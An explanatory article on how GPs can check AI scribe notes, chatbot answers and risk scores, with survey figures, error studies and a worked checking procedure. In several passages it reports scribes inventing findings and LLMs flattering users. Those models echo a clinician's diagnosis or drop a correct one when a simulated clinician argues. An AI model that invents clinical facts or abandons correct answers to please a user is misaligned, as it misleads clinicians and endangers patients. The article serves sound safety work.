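# Keeping primary care clinicians able to judge AI outputs

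## AI tools in primary care and what it means to appraise their outputs

Primary care is the part of a health system that people reach first, and includes general practitioners (GPs) or family doctors, practice nurses and local clinics. Its clinicians see every kind of complaint, treat most of them themselves and decide who needs a specialist. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, many of them have started using artificial intelligence (AI) to draft notes, answer clinical questions, suggest diagnoses and sort patients by urgency. The clinician still signs the note and writes the prescription, and is responsible for both.

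That arrangement protects patients only if the clinician can tell a good AI output from a bad one. Here, an AI output is anything an AI tool gives a clinician to use: a note, a summary, an answer, a recommendation, an alert or a risk score. Critical appraisal means deciding, before acting on an output, whether it is correct, complete and right for the patient.

### Four kinds of tool

An AI scribe records the conversation between doctor and patient, transcribes it and condenses the transcript into a structured note. Unlike ordinary dictation software, it captures both voices. *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care* (Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues, 2026) found that GPs were using scribes for notes, referral letters and messages to patients. Respondents named 34 products, most often Heidi Health and Accurx Scribe.

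A large language model (LLM) is an AI system, trained on text, that writes fluent answers in ordinary language. A GP can type a question and get back a list of possible diagnoses, a treatment plan or a summary of a guideline. Most GPs who do this use general-purpose chatbots. *Generative artificial intelligence adoption and the future of the primary care profession* (Blease, Garcia Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) found that 67% of UK GPs who use generative AI (systems that produce new text or images) use ChatGPT. Specialised medical products instead retrieve passages from guidelines and journals, then write the answer from those passages. Liliana Laranjo, a digital health researcher at the University of Sydney and lead author of a *Lancet* paper on AI in primary care, says in The Medical Republic's *AI can do much to improve primary care, if you’re careful* that such products cost money and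 are not yet common in Australia.

Decision support inside the patient record usually appears without the clinician asking for it. It may be a warning that two drugs interact, a prompt to order a test or a suggested diagnosis. *AI and Primary Care* (Katonai, Arvai and Mesko) reviewed 73 studies of AI in primary care up to April 2024, including 21 on early intervention and decision support. In one, a program that read electrocardiograms (tracings of the heart's electrical activity) raised diagnoses of heart failure with a weakly pumping heart from 1.6% to 2.1%.

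Triage software ranks patients' online requests by medical urgency. RCGP's *Over 1 in 4 GPs use AI at work* (2025) describes this use in British surgeries. Risk tools use a patient's record to calculate the probability that the patient has, or will develop, a particular disease.

Vendors are now merging these forms. Heidi has added a module that analyses the summary of a consultation and makes recommendations about it. According to *GPs’ AI scribe use doubles in one year* (Wisbey, 2025), Australia's medicines and devices regulator does not class a scribe as a medical device if it only transcribes and translates, but does if it generates a diagnosis or treatment the doctor never stated. The person checking the output may then see, on a single screen, both a record of what people said and a suggestion that nobody in the room made. Some GPs already use scribes for help with clinical decisions,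 which 20 of the 216 current users who described their use to Derksen and colleagues mentioned.

### How widely GPs use them

Estimates of the share of GPs using AI tools range from 14% to 52%, and much of the difference arises because the surveys reached different groups and asked different questions. The largest UK survey is *How are GPs using AI?*, published in December 2025 by the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP). Charlotte Blease and her colleagues run an annual survey through Doctors.net.uk, a professional network. *General practitioners’ adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Blease, Hagström and colleagues, 2025) reports the round before the 2026 one. *Ambient AI in primary care* (Blease, Kharko and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey about scribes alone, run through the same network. For Australia,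 The Medical Republic's *How many GPs are actually using AI scribes?* (2026) reports a survey that the medical news site ran with the education company Healthed. Wisbey's article reports a reader poll on newsGP, the news site of the Royal Australian College of General Practitioners.

| Survey | Fieldwork | Who answered | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blease and colleagues, 2025 round | January 2025 | 1,005 UK GPs | Purposely using generative AI in any aspect of clinical practice | 25% |
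| Nuffield Trust | July–August 2025 | 2,108 UK GPs | Currently using any AI tool in clinical practice | 28% |
| *Ambient AI in primary care* | August 2025 | 1,003 UK GPs | Currently using an AI scribe | 14% |
| Derksen and colleagues | September–October 2025 | 598 UK GPs | Currently using an AI scribe | 40% |
| Wisbey (newsGP poll) | November 2025 | Australian newsGP readers | Using AI scribes "in your general practice" | 40% |
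| Blease and colleagues, 2026 round | January 2026 | 1,004 UK GPs | Same as the 2025 round | 52% |
| The Medical Republic | May 2026 | 1,535 Australian GPs | "Do you use an AI scribe for consulting?" | 18.7% |

The Australian figures are compatible because they come from different questions. A GP who doesn't use a scribe can truthfully answer yes to the newsGP question if a colleague uses one. The Healthed question is about personal use, so 18.7% is the better estimate of how many Australian GPs have scribe notes to check. Among users, 37.3% run the scribe in at least four out of five consultations, so they have many notes to check.

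The British gap between 14% and 40% is harder to explain, because both surveys asked about current scribe use and took place within weeks of each other. Derksen and colleagues recruited through a market research company, and 73% of their sample was under 45. Yet age made no clear difference to scribe use within that sample, so youth alone cannot account for the gap. The Nuffield Trust data fit the lower figure better. Of 597 AI users who named their tasks, 57% used AI for clinical documentation, which is about 16% of everyone surveyed. None of these samples is fully representative. RCGP's *GP Voice Survey 2025 Findings Report* (2025) gives a response rate of 4.95% for the survey behind the Nuffield figures.

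Use has grown fast since, from 25% to 52% between the two Blease surveys, which were a year apart. Both surveys put the same core question to the same network, so a change of wording cannot easily explain the rise, though the questionnaire may still account for some of it. In the 2025 results Heidi Health appears among the "other" tools that respondents typed in, while in 2026 it has its own line, and a GP who had not thought of a scribe as generative AI may have counted it the second time. The question also sets a low bar, since a GP could answer yes to the 2025 version after using such a tool on purpose even once.

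Documentation is the most common use in every one of these surveys that asked about tasks, but use for clinical reasoning is no longer rare. In January 2026, 28% of generative AI users used it for possible diagnoses and 27% for treatment options, in each case about one in seven of all responding GPs. In the Nuffield Trust survey, 15% of all GPs used at least one tool they had obtained independently of their practice. In the 2025 Blease round, 95% had received no training from their employer in using generative AI.

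### Appraising an output is different from appraising a study

Doctors already use "critical appraisal" to mean judging whether a published study's methods support its conclusions. A GP can appraise a study of an AI tool in the same way, and will learn how often the tool errs, in which patients, and compared with what, none of which a single case could show. For example, Laranjo says that most medical algorithms are trained on data from mostly European, white and male patients, and may perform worse for everyone else. A GP could not detect this from one plausible risk score for one woman of South Asian descent.

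A study measures how often a tool makes errors. If a good trial finds a serious error in one in fifty AI scribe notes, a GP reading a note still does not know whether it contains one. The trial also describes only the version the researchers tested, which the vendor may have since replaced.

Clinicians can catch specific errors by appraising individual outputs, but they learn very little this way about a tool's general reliability. Derksen and colleagues mention scribes that confused "did" with "did not". A GP who was in the room can catch that slip at once, however well the product did in its trials. But if she corrects nothing for a week, the scribe may have made no errors or she may have missed them all. Risk scores are even harder to judge this way, because a cancer that the tool scored as unlikely may take months to become apparent. A practice therefore needs both kinds of appraisal,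 and clinicians still need to check the output for each patient even when a study of the tool is favourable.

### What the check requires

Appraising an AI output depends first on clinical knowledge, because the worst errors may not be visible in the text. The Medical Republic's *The GP AI learning dilemma* recounts a case from Vikram Palit, a children's respiratory physician in Australia. A doctor needed a dose of the antibiotic vancomycin for a child with complex illness and poor kidney function, and an AI tool gave three options. Each would have been reasonable for some patients, but the tool left out the right course for this child, which was to call the infectious diseases team. An experienced clinician would have recognised that. This is a hospital case, but similar errors can occur in general practice. A GP who asks a chatbot how to treat a patient's back pain may get a sound list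 of painkillers and exercises when the patient has new numbness between the legs and needs to go to hospital that night.

The clinician also has to know how the particular tool fails. Laranjo and her co-authors warn that LLMs can endorse a user's flawed reasoning, so a GP who types in a favoured diagnosis hoping for a second opinion may only get agreement. Public chatbots often have access only to the abstracts of paywalled articles. They can also base an answer on weak or outdated evidence without changing tone. The accompanying explanation offers little protection, because a convincing one can increase trust without making the answer more correct.

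A GP also needs the source material to appraise an output. She can check a note against her own memory of the consultation or a transcript, an answer against the guideline behind it, and a risk score against the data that went into it. Memory is less dependable than it seems. Rob Hosking, who chairs the Australian college's technology committee, told newsGP that notes a doctor has not written herself are "not immediately obvious in your memory".

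Appraising outputs takes time, which GPs hope the tools will save. Hosking says that the doctor must check every note, but that it is tempting to just press "import" when in a hurry. A proper check would therefore use up part of the time saving that makes a scribe attractive. Laranjo notes that trials have not consistently shown that scribes save GPs time overall.

Last, clinicians have to be free to disagree with the output. In June 2025 NHS England wrote to GPs about AI scribes that did not meet its standards and repeated that the individual user or practice is liable. That liability makes sense only if doctors can edit or reject an output without justifying the decision to a manager each time. A trainee whose supervisor trusts the software, or a salaried doctor working under a protocol that treats its answer as the default, may notice an error and leave it uncorrected.

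### Why general practice is a hard place to check

Patients come to a GP early in an illness, with symptoms such as tiredness, a cough or a stomach ache that do not yet indicate a particular cause. At this stage a trivial illness and a dangerous one can look the same. The GP may then be unable to confirm or refute an AI suggestion that day, because the evidence needed does not exist yet.

Serious disease is also uncommon among the people a GP sees, which lowers a model's positive predictive value, the share of its alerts that are correct. Katonai and colleagues cite a model that predicted bowel cancer from patient records with 73% sensitivity (it flagged 73 of every 100 people who had the cancer) and 84% specificity (it left unflagged 84 of every 100 who did not). If, for illustration, 100 of 10,000 patients had the cancer, the model would flag 73 of them, along with 16% of the 9,900 patients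 without it, which is 1,584 people. Of its 1,657 alerts, 73 would be correct, or 4.4%. If 1,000 of the 10,000 had the cancer, as might be so in a group that doctors had already selected for worrying symptoms, about 34% of the alerts would be correct.

A GP who dismissed every one of these alerts would be right more than 95 times in 100, but would miss all 73 cancers that the model had found. GPs who see these alerts learn from experience, correctly, that most are wrong, and could easily start to ignore them.

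Primary care consultations are short, and clinicians' days are full. *AI and smarter systems help doctors reclaim time for patients* (2026) reports on a survey of more than 4,600 UK doctors and is published by their regulator, the General Medical Council (GMC). In the survey, 60% of GPs and 41% of all doctors found it difficult at least weekly to provide the care they would like. GPs also mostly decide alone with the patient, whereas on a hospital ward a pharmacist, a nurse and a senior doctor may all look at the same prescription within a day, and any of them may query it.

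Much of what a GP knows about a patient is not in the record. She may know that the woman who reports being "a bit tired" never normally complains, or that a son manages the tablets at home and does it badly. An AI output can be correct given the record and still wrong for the patient, and checking it against the record will not reveal the error. Locum doctors, who fill in at practices where they may never have met the patients, have the least of this knowledge. They also rely on AI for diagnosis more than any other group. In the January 2026 survey, 47% of locums who used generative AI used it to suggest diagnoses, against 21% of GP partners. The locum figure is based on only 66 people, but the direction of the difference is worrying.

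### Terms for what goes wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output, or to miss what it leaves out, without checking independently. According to Laranjo, it grows as clinicians come to trust a tool that performs well most of the time and stop checking it so closely. A GP may then follow a wrong prompt. For example, if triage software grades a message about "indigestion" as routine, she may book the patient for next week without reading the line where he says the pain spreads to his jaw when he climbs stairs. She may also miss a problem the software doesn't flag. For example, she may prescribe the antibiotic trimethoprim and assume it is safe because no warning appears. The patient also takes methotrexate, which is dangerous in combination with trimethoprim, but the software has no record of it because the hospital supplies it and it is not on the practice's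 medication list.

Over-reliance means accepting AI advice that is wrong. For example, a GP asks a chatbot whether a patient with severely reduced kidney function can take nitrofurantoin for a bladder infection. The chatbot answers yes, and she prescribes a drug that works poorly and does more harm in such patients. One cause is automation bias. Another is lack of knowledge, since a GP may think hard about the answer and still not know enough to reject it.

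Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring AI advice that is right. For example, a GP who has seen dozens of false cancer alerts might dismiss the alert for a man with mild anaemia who does have bowel cancer. A warning that makes clinicians more suspicious of all AI advice may reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance by as much.

The remaining terms describe what happens to the clinician over months and years. Deskilling is losing a skill because a tool now does the work. For example, a GP who has read electrocardiograms well for a decade may start leaving them to the machine's printed interpretation, and eventually be unable to read a tracing without it. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that 88% of 1,692 US doctors from all specialties were at least mildly concerned about skill loss, though this figure does not measure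 actual loss.

Never-skilling is failing to acquire a skill because a tool did the work during training. The Medical Republic credits the term to a 2026 article in *Nature Medicine* by a team at Duke-NUS, a medical school in Singapore. Palit describes a student who named the right diagnosis in a teaching case but couldn't suggest any others when asked what else it could be. A trainee GP in that position can repeat a chatbot's first suggestion but has no alternatives to compare it with.

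Mis-skilling is learning something false by taking an AI error as correct. For example, a trainee in Britain might ask a chatbot when to diagnose high blood pressure and get 130/80, the American threshold, instead of the 140/90 that British guidance uses for clinic readings. She might then apply the American threshold for years, even when she isn't using AI.

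## Checking a note or letter written by an AI scribe

A GP checking an AI scribe's note was at the consultation, so she has a better source to check against than she has for most AI outputs. But errors are easy to miss because the draft is fluent and mostly right, and she often reads it with another patient waiting. Knowing how the software produces a note helps her find them, because each stage introduces different errors.

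### From speech to note

A speech recognition program transcribes the recording, and an LLM then selects what looks clinically relevant and arranges it under headings such as history, examination, assessment and plan. The LLM also writes referral letters, so the same errors can reach a hospital. In one product, Abridge, the LLM also draws on earlier notes and diagnoses in the patient's record (Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin, 2026, *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare*). A wrong line in such a product's draft may therefore come from an earlier visit rather than today's conversation.

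The recording contains only what somebody said audibly, so it leaves out anything the GP sees or feels but doesn't say aloud. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, put 142 recorded, simulated or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes. In one consultation, a patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer to the question about allergies, and the note listed a definite aspirin allergy. A doctor who believed the note might withhold aspirin during a heart attack.

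Transcription often garbles drug names. In one note Fox and colleagues examined, Cetraben, a skin moisturiser, became cetirizine, an antihistamine. Abridge's own tests found that its program makes about one error for every eight words, though it captures 97% of medical terms. The software also has to identify who is speaking. *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 30 US clinicians, half of them in primary care. Some had seen a spouse's transplant attributed to the patient. In another case, a nurse came in to discuss someone else's chemotherapy, and the draft included that discussion.

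The LLM's errors are harder to predict, because it determines both what the note leaves out and how firmly the rest is stated. In the Fox recordings, one doctor prescribed up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, but the note gave half that dose, 500 mg up to four times a day. Two of the three scribes produced physical examination findings for telephone consultations. Notes also recorded an electrocardiogram as done that day when the patient had yet to book it, and recorded that a patient with swollen knees had denied swelling. Clinicians told Guo and colleagues that a diagnosis they had called possible could appear as definite, and that patients' negative answers to their questions were often missing. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* (Draper, Cox and colleagues, 2025) found that scribes commonly left out patients' worries, such as stress at work or a fear of cancer or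 dementia.

### How many notes contain errors

Draper and colleagues gave seven scribes the same recordings of eight consultations, performed by actors in a simulated British surgery. They compared each note with a human-checked transcript, and four doctors graded the errors for severity. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) used real patients instead. In a pilot at a Californian health system, 31 doctors, three-quarters of them in family practice or internal medicine, assessed a sample of their own scribe notes. Fox and colleagues had AI models identify possible errors and then try to refute each one, and counted only those the models failed to refute.

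| Study | Notes | Who judged | Omissions | False statements | Potentially serious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draper and colleagues | 56, from 8 acted consultations | Researchers; four doctors for severity | 83.8% of errors | 16.1% of errors | 5.3% of omissions, 18.8% of invented statements |
| Taylor and colleagues | 356, from real visits | The doctor who saw the patient | 18% of notes | Invented: 11.5% of notes; misattributed or wrongly included: 9.3% | 5.3% of notes |
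| Fox and colleagues | 565, from 142 consultations | AI models; two clinicians checked samples | 15.4% of notes | 62.8% of errors | 77% of graded errors |

Taylor's 5.3%, or about one note in nineteen, is probably the most useful figure here for a practice because it comes from real visits, mostly in primary care. The serious errors included a false diagnosis of diabetes and an instruction the doctor never gave, to start aspirin for ankle pain. The true rate may well be higher, since doctors could report only the errors they noticed. They were also volunteers using a product from mid-2024.

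In the Draper test, invented statements were more likely than omissions to be severe, meaning that they could at least delay a diagnosis or affect treatment. But omissions were so much more common that they still made up 60% of the severe errors. A GP therefore can't safely concentrate on only one kind of error.

Fox and colleagues found at least one error in 31.3% of notes, and in 43.4% of those from British primary care consultations, in which real clinicians saw actors. The scribes had no access to patient records, which made them more likely to invent names and dates. Excluding those errors, the overall figure is 24.8%. Two clinicians upheld 32 of the 33 errors they checked. But the count depends heavily on how strict the reviewer is. When the researchers told one of the AI reviewers to apply the standard of an informal read before signing, the share of notes in which it found an error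 rose from 28% to 97% in a sample of 115. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and its lead author works at a company, Composo.

An error rate also depends on whether it counts sentences or notes. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a count by Asgari and colleagues, who had clinicians check 12,999 sentences from LLM-written notes and found that 1.47% were invented. This rate is per sentence, so it can't be compared directly with one note in three. If each note had 20 sentences and the errors fell at random, about a quarter of notes would contain an invented sentence.

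None of the three studies in the table graded doctors' own notes alongside the scribes'. MDLinx's *AI scribes hit the 'modest savings' chapter* reports that, in a comparison using standardised primary care visits, notes by 18 clinicians scored better than notes from 11 scribes on every measure, including accuracy. Fox and colleagues cite a scribe company's evaluation that found something invented in 31% of scribe notes, but also in 20% of the notes that doctors wrote for the same visits.

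### Why omissions are harder to spot

Omissions are harder to spot than false statements. When a GP reads "no known allergies", she can compare it with what the patient told her and may notice the mismatch. To find an omission, she has to recall the consultation without a prompt from the text and notice that part of it is missing.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that AI checkers have the same difficulty. They gave LLMs a transcript with two versions of a note, one flawed and one clean, and measured how often the LLMs rated the flawed note lower. Guessing would give a rate of 0.5. The LLMs' rate was between 0.79 and 0.94 when the flaw was something added or altered, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when something was missing. The LLMs did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. Even so,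 the two versions of this method caught only 25% and 37% of the notes with an omission, so a practice can't leave the checking to a second program. The experiment didn't involve clinicians, but a person can easily copy this method.

### A checking procedure

The steps below, except the listing step, draw on advice from Draper and colleagues and from Fox and colleagues. Neither team tested whether checking in this order catches more errors.

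1. **Check before the next patient comes in.** Before opening the draft, list from memory why the patient came, what worried them, what the examination showed, what was decided and when they should come back. A few words for each are enough. The list has to come first, because after reading a fluent draft it is hard to tell what one remembers from what one has just read.
2. **Read the high-risk items first.** Start with medicines and allergies: the name, the dose, how often, and whether the doctor started the drug, stopped it or only discussed it. Next come the negatives, such as "no chest pain". Did anyone ask? For each examination finding, the question is whether the examination took place. In the follow-up plan, look for tests recorded as done that nobody has yet booked.
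3. **Look for what is missing.** Go through the list from step 1 and find each item in the note. Draper and colleagues found that scribes most often dropped social circumstances and worries, normal findings and symptoms the patient had described. This is also the time to add anything the GP saw but nobody said.
4. **Correct the draft.** Notes repeat themselves, so an error in the history may recur in the plan or in the letter. Put back any "possibly" or "likely" that the LLM removed. The transcript can settle a doubt, but it may not exist for long: the health network that Aslim and colleagues studied keeps transcripts for 30 days.
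5. **Sign.** Before a letter goes out, read it once more as the person receiving it, and check who is to do what. One scribe in the Draper test recorded that the patient should contact a service, when in fact the service was going to contact the patient.

### The procedure applied to one consultation

Mr Evans, an invented patient, is 58 and has never smoked. He has had a dry cough for two weeks, since a cold, and takes ramipril for high blood pressure. He hasn't coughed up blood or lost weight, and his chest sounds clear. The GP says the cold is the likely cause. She adds that ramipril can also cause a cough and that they could stop it, then changes her mind and says to leave it for now. If he is no better in two weeks he should ring, and she will arrange a chest X-ray. While putting on his coat he mentions that his brother died of lung cancer last year and that he has been lying awake.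 The scribe produces this draft:

> 58-year-old man with a two-week history of dry cough following a cold. No coughing up of blood, no weight loss. Never smoked. On examination, chest clear. Impression: likely post-viral cough, possible contribution from ramipril. Plan: stop ramipril. Call in two weeks if no better, for chest X-ray.

Before opening the scribe's draft, the GP jots down "cough, scared, brother, chest clear, leave tablets, two weeks". She reads the medicines first and finds "stop ramipril", which contradicts "leave tablets" in her list. The transcript confirms that she suggested stopping the drug and then withdrew the suggestion. If she had missed the error, a colleague might have taken ramipril off the patient's repeat prescription and left his blood pressure untreated. Fox and colleagues found the same kind of error in a real product. A doctor proposed a thumb splint and immediately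 withdrew the suggestion, but the note read "Thumb spica applied".

The negatives, the examination and the follow-up plan all match what she remembers. With the ramipril line corrected, every sentence in the note is true, so she could reread it several times and still miss the second error, which is an omission. She finds it only when she returns to her list and checks whether the note mentions Mr Evans's brother. She adds that Mr Evans is worried about lung cancer because his brother died of it last year. Without that line, whoever takes his call in two weeks wouldn't know the family history or why he sounds so anxious about a cough.

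### How much clinicians change

Most edits are small. In the 960 notes from the Taylor pilot for which the supplier could measure edits, doctors changed a median of 9% of the words. They left 14.9% of the notes unchanged. Individual doctors' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% of words. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) sorted 207 clinicians by how heavily they edited. Of these, 84.5% were moderate editors, 13.5% changed far more, and four people accepted drafts almost untouched.

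Doctors may have read the notes they didn't edit. Doctors in the same pilot had no concerns about 68% of the notes they assessed, so many drafts may have needed no correction.

When clinicians do edit, they mostly change clinical content. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 200 edited notes by 73 clinicians. Of the edits, 40.0% involved tests, procedures and orders, 30.3% symptoms, 27.3% medicines and 25.9% diagnoses. Only 4.1% changed how certain a statement sounded. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) found that replacement edits added doubt more often than they removed it, which fits the complaint that drafts sound too sure.

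The evidence on change over time comes from Aslim and colleagues, who followed 1,868 US physicians between May 2024 and November 2025. Physicians kept 80 to 90% of the AI text unaltered, and the monthly averages look roughly flat from the first month on. But the researchers also report that physicians accepted a larger share of the text as they gained experience, and became more likely to keep a draft at all. Physicians were about 5 percentage points more likely to keep a draft in months two to five than in their first month, and about 12 points more likely in months six to twelve.

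Aslim and colleagues think that physicians learned to structure their consultations so that the scribe worked better. The product may also have improved, or the physicians may have checked less. The acceptance figures are consistent with all three explanations, and the study, a working paper, did not count the errors left in signed notes. A practice would have to test its own doctors to know which explanation applies to them, for example by seeding notes with errors.

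### Is writing the note part of the thinking?

Chireka, a British GP, argues in *GPs are adopting AI faster than we understand it* that writing the note is part of how a doctor weighs the risks and works out what is going on with the patient. He imagines a woman who complains of tiredness, mentions that things at home have been difficult, and looks away. A GP writing her own note would put down "possible depression". An AI scribe's note would include the tiredness and the difficulties at home, but not the GP's suspicion of depression.

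A GP could fix that note by adding a line. The more serious worry is that she might never think of depression, because she didn't have to sum up the visit in her own words. In *I Was an Enthusiastic Early Adopter of AI Scribes*, benngooch gives a doctor's reasons for no longer using them. One is that a record of everything no longer shows what the doctor chose to record. ICENet's *The Listening Machine* (2026) applies the argument mainly to learners, who may work out their assessment by writing the note, whereas a senior doctor may see the note as a task to get through.

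Editing a draft instead of writing the note could mean less thinking if the doctor would otherwise still be working out the case as she writes. An experienced GP has almost certainly finished thinking before she writes up a sore throat, but she may not have with the tired woman. For her, editing would probably lose little in simple consultations and more in complicated ones. A trainee may still be thinking in either case. Doctors didn't always put much thought into their notes before scribes, though. Fox and colleagues cite a study of hospital records in which 54 to 78% of the text duplicated earlier notes.

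Those who favour scribes reply that typing also has a drawback, because it takes the clinician's attention away from the patient. The ICENet author, an attending physician, describes being able to listen so that the patient felt heard, instead of listening for details to document. In *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden*, a 2025 US study, clinicians reported feeling more engaged with patients and finding documentation less mentally taxing. The Medical Republic reports that patients seem to like scribes because the GP looks at them instead of at a screen.

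An essay in The Pharos (2026) rejects this reply. It argues that the pressures that produced electronic records also fragmented doctors' attention, so removing the typing won't restore it. In the Aslim data, physicians spent less time writing notes once they had access to the scribe, and they saw five or six more patients a month. At least some of the time saved therefore went into extra appointments, in a country where doctors' pay often depends on volume. The data don't show whether each patient got more or less attention.

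Reports conflict on how AI scribes affect clinicians' memory of visits. Medical Economics (2026) describes a review that mentions clinicians who did not recognise their own notes, or did not remember the patient at the next visit. In the 2025 US study, clinicians said that scribe notes helped them recall visits in more detail than they would have captured themselves. Both could be true, since doctors may remember less unaided but still be better informed once they open the note. Anecdotes and self-reports can't show how much doctors remember, or whether their reasoning has changed.

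A GP who is persuaded by Chireka can still use a scribe. The clinicians Guo and colleagues interviewed could insert each section of the draft separately, so a GP with a similar product could accept the history and write the assessment and plan herself.

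## Checking a clinical answer, a recommendation or a risk score

To check a chatbot's diagnosis or a risk warning, a GP has to compare it with her own reasoning, the patient's record and a source other than the tool. She can't check it against her memory of a consultation, as she can with a scribe's note.

Clinicians can record their own view before checking what information the tool had. They can then find the claim that would change management, check it against a guideline or the cited source, and consider whether it applies to this patient. Finally, they decide and record the reason. Researchers have tested some of these steps, but separately and mostly on written cases. The full sequence is worth the time only when the output could change what happens to the patient.

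*Knowledge Engine, Wisdom System* (Sturmberg and Martin, 2026) gives an example of the errors the steps have to catch. A 68-year-old woman with diabetes and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease common in smokers, sees her GP after a visit to the emergency department. An AI system accurately summarises the hospital's changes to her medicines. When the GP asks for a management plan, it recommends a higher dose of the diabetes drug metformin, help to stop smoking and a switch of inhalers. Each suggestion is plausible, but the woman has never smoked, has not tolerated metformin well in the past, has borderline kidney function and already uses her inhalers very well.

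### Record one's own view first

Before opening the tool, the GP writes down the diagnosis she thinks most likely, the one she most needs to rule out, and what she plans to do. One line is enough. A hurried GP who asks the tool first and then judges whether its answer sounds right may never form her own view, so she won't notice a disagreement that could alert her to a wrong answer. Rughani (2026), in *Ten top tips on GP-AI (a pro-human provocation)*, recommends thinking first and then asking the AI "What am I missing?" instead of "What is the diagnosis?"

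In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, a 2026 paper in *npj Digital Medicine*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested whether it matters if doctors see an AI's analysis before or after giving their own answers. Seventy US doctors, all but two in internal medicine, had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. They used a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to compare its own analysis with the doctor's. One group of 27 saw the AI's analysis before answering. The other 43 answered first, using ordinary resources such as Google and PubMed (a database of medical research), then pasted the case and their answers into the system and could revise those answers. Two physicians scored each answer without knowing which group it came from.

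Doctors averaged 75% with ordinary resources alone, 82% when the AI came second and 85% when it came first. Both gains over ordinary resources were statistically significant. The AI alone averaged 87%. The order made no clear difference to the overall score, because the 3-point gap could easily be chance and the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about 10 points. But on the final diagnosis and the next steps, doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9% higher, a statistically significant difference.

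So the trial provides no evidence that thinking first leads to better answers. It is less informative about catching errors, because the AI alone outscored the unaided doctors by 12 points, so doctors could score higher by following it more closely even if they became worse at spotting its mistakes. The researchers also didn't plant errors to see who noticed them. Some doctors did replace a better answer with a worse one. In the group that answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the doctor saw the AI's output, but fell in 12.

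Other comparisons don't support the think-first rule any better. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), accuracy rose substantially whether doctors consulted the AI after reaching a diagnosis or while still working on it. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 studies by Liu and colleagues, in which clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when the work passed from clinician to AI or from AI to clinician.

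The case for writing down one's own view therefore rests on how it helps a GP check the tool's answers. It shows her where she and the tool disagree, and it keeps her practising the reasoning she needs to judge the next answer. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) similarly describes well-judged reliance as forming hypotheses first, treating the output as one piece of evidence and verifying any disagreement. He presents this as a conceptual framework and does not measure its effect on patients.

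### Check what information the tool had

The GP should keep her own view on her notepad and leave it out of the question she types. Everett and colleagues told the AI to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answers, but the answers still influenced it. In a sample of cases where the AI had received the doctor's answers, its own analysis included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% where it had not. The trial did not test having doctors write down their view and withhold it from the AI, which would probably be better.

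*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in 21 versions of eight models, using 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each model analysed a case alone and then again with a clinician's reasoning attached. When that reasoning left out the correct diagnosis, the models listed it less often, by an average of 5.4 percentage points. The rate fell by 29.8 points for GPT-4o but did not fall for Gemini 3 Pro at its highest reasoning setting. When the reasoning came from an expert, the models listed the correct diagnosis more often, by 20.4 points, partly because they could copy it from the expert. No clinicians took part in these simulations, and vendors have since released newer models.

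If the GP does include her opinion, she can limit the damage by adding that she is unsure. A sentence such as "I am not confident in my reasoning" recovered the lost accuracy in all three models that Lopez and colleagues tried it on, but it did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the clinician's most dangerous suggestions.

Arguing with the tool is a poor check too, because whether it changes its answer doesn't reliably show whether the answer was right. Primary care physicians in the United States and the Netherlands interviewed for *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care* said they tested answers by asking further questions. But when Lopez and colleagues had a simulated clinician argue for a plausible wrong diagnosis, GPT-4o abandoned the correct one 97% of the time. The versions of GPT-5 with extended reasoning did so only 6 to 7% of the time, but when they were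 wrong and the clinician argued for the right diagnosis, they switched to it in only about a quarter of cases.

Missing information does as much harm as a leading question. A hurried GP assumes that a tool built into the patient record has used the whole record, when it may have used only the latest discharge letter. As a result, a woman who has never smoked can be given advice on quitting. Before relying on an answer, the GP can check that it reflects the patient's age, kidney function, allergies, current medicines and, where relevant, pregnancy. With a chatbot, she can do this by rereading what she typed.

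### Find the claim that matters and check it

A chatbot's answer may contain a dozen statements, and nobody can check them all between patients. *Using Large Language Models to Address Contextual Questions in Systematic Reviews* reports that evaluating and fact-checking LLM answers to background questions took 10 to 60 minutes per review. The GP therefore looks for the claim that would lead her to do the wrong thing if it were wrong. This is usually a drug, a dose, a threshold for treatment or an assurance that something can wait. In the COPD example it is the metformin dose, because the extra metformin could make the woman ill, while mistaken advice to stop smoking would only waste her time.

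Clinicians may take a shortcut by checking only what is easiest to look up, or by reading the answer through to see if it seems generally sound. Either way, nine correct statements can make a false tenth one look reliable. The answer may also omit the decisive point. If the GP herself has written "exclude a clot" and the answer never mentions clots, she has to resolve that discrepancy before she looks up anything else.

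She then checks the claim against something the tool did not write, such as the national guideline, the local formulary (the list of recommended medicines) or the cited source. In the COPD example, asking the chatbot whether the advice was safe produced only legalistic disclaimers, though asking is quicker than checking elsewhere.

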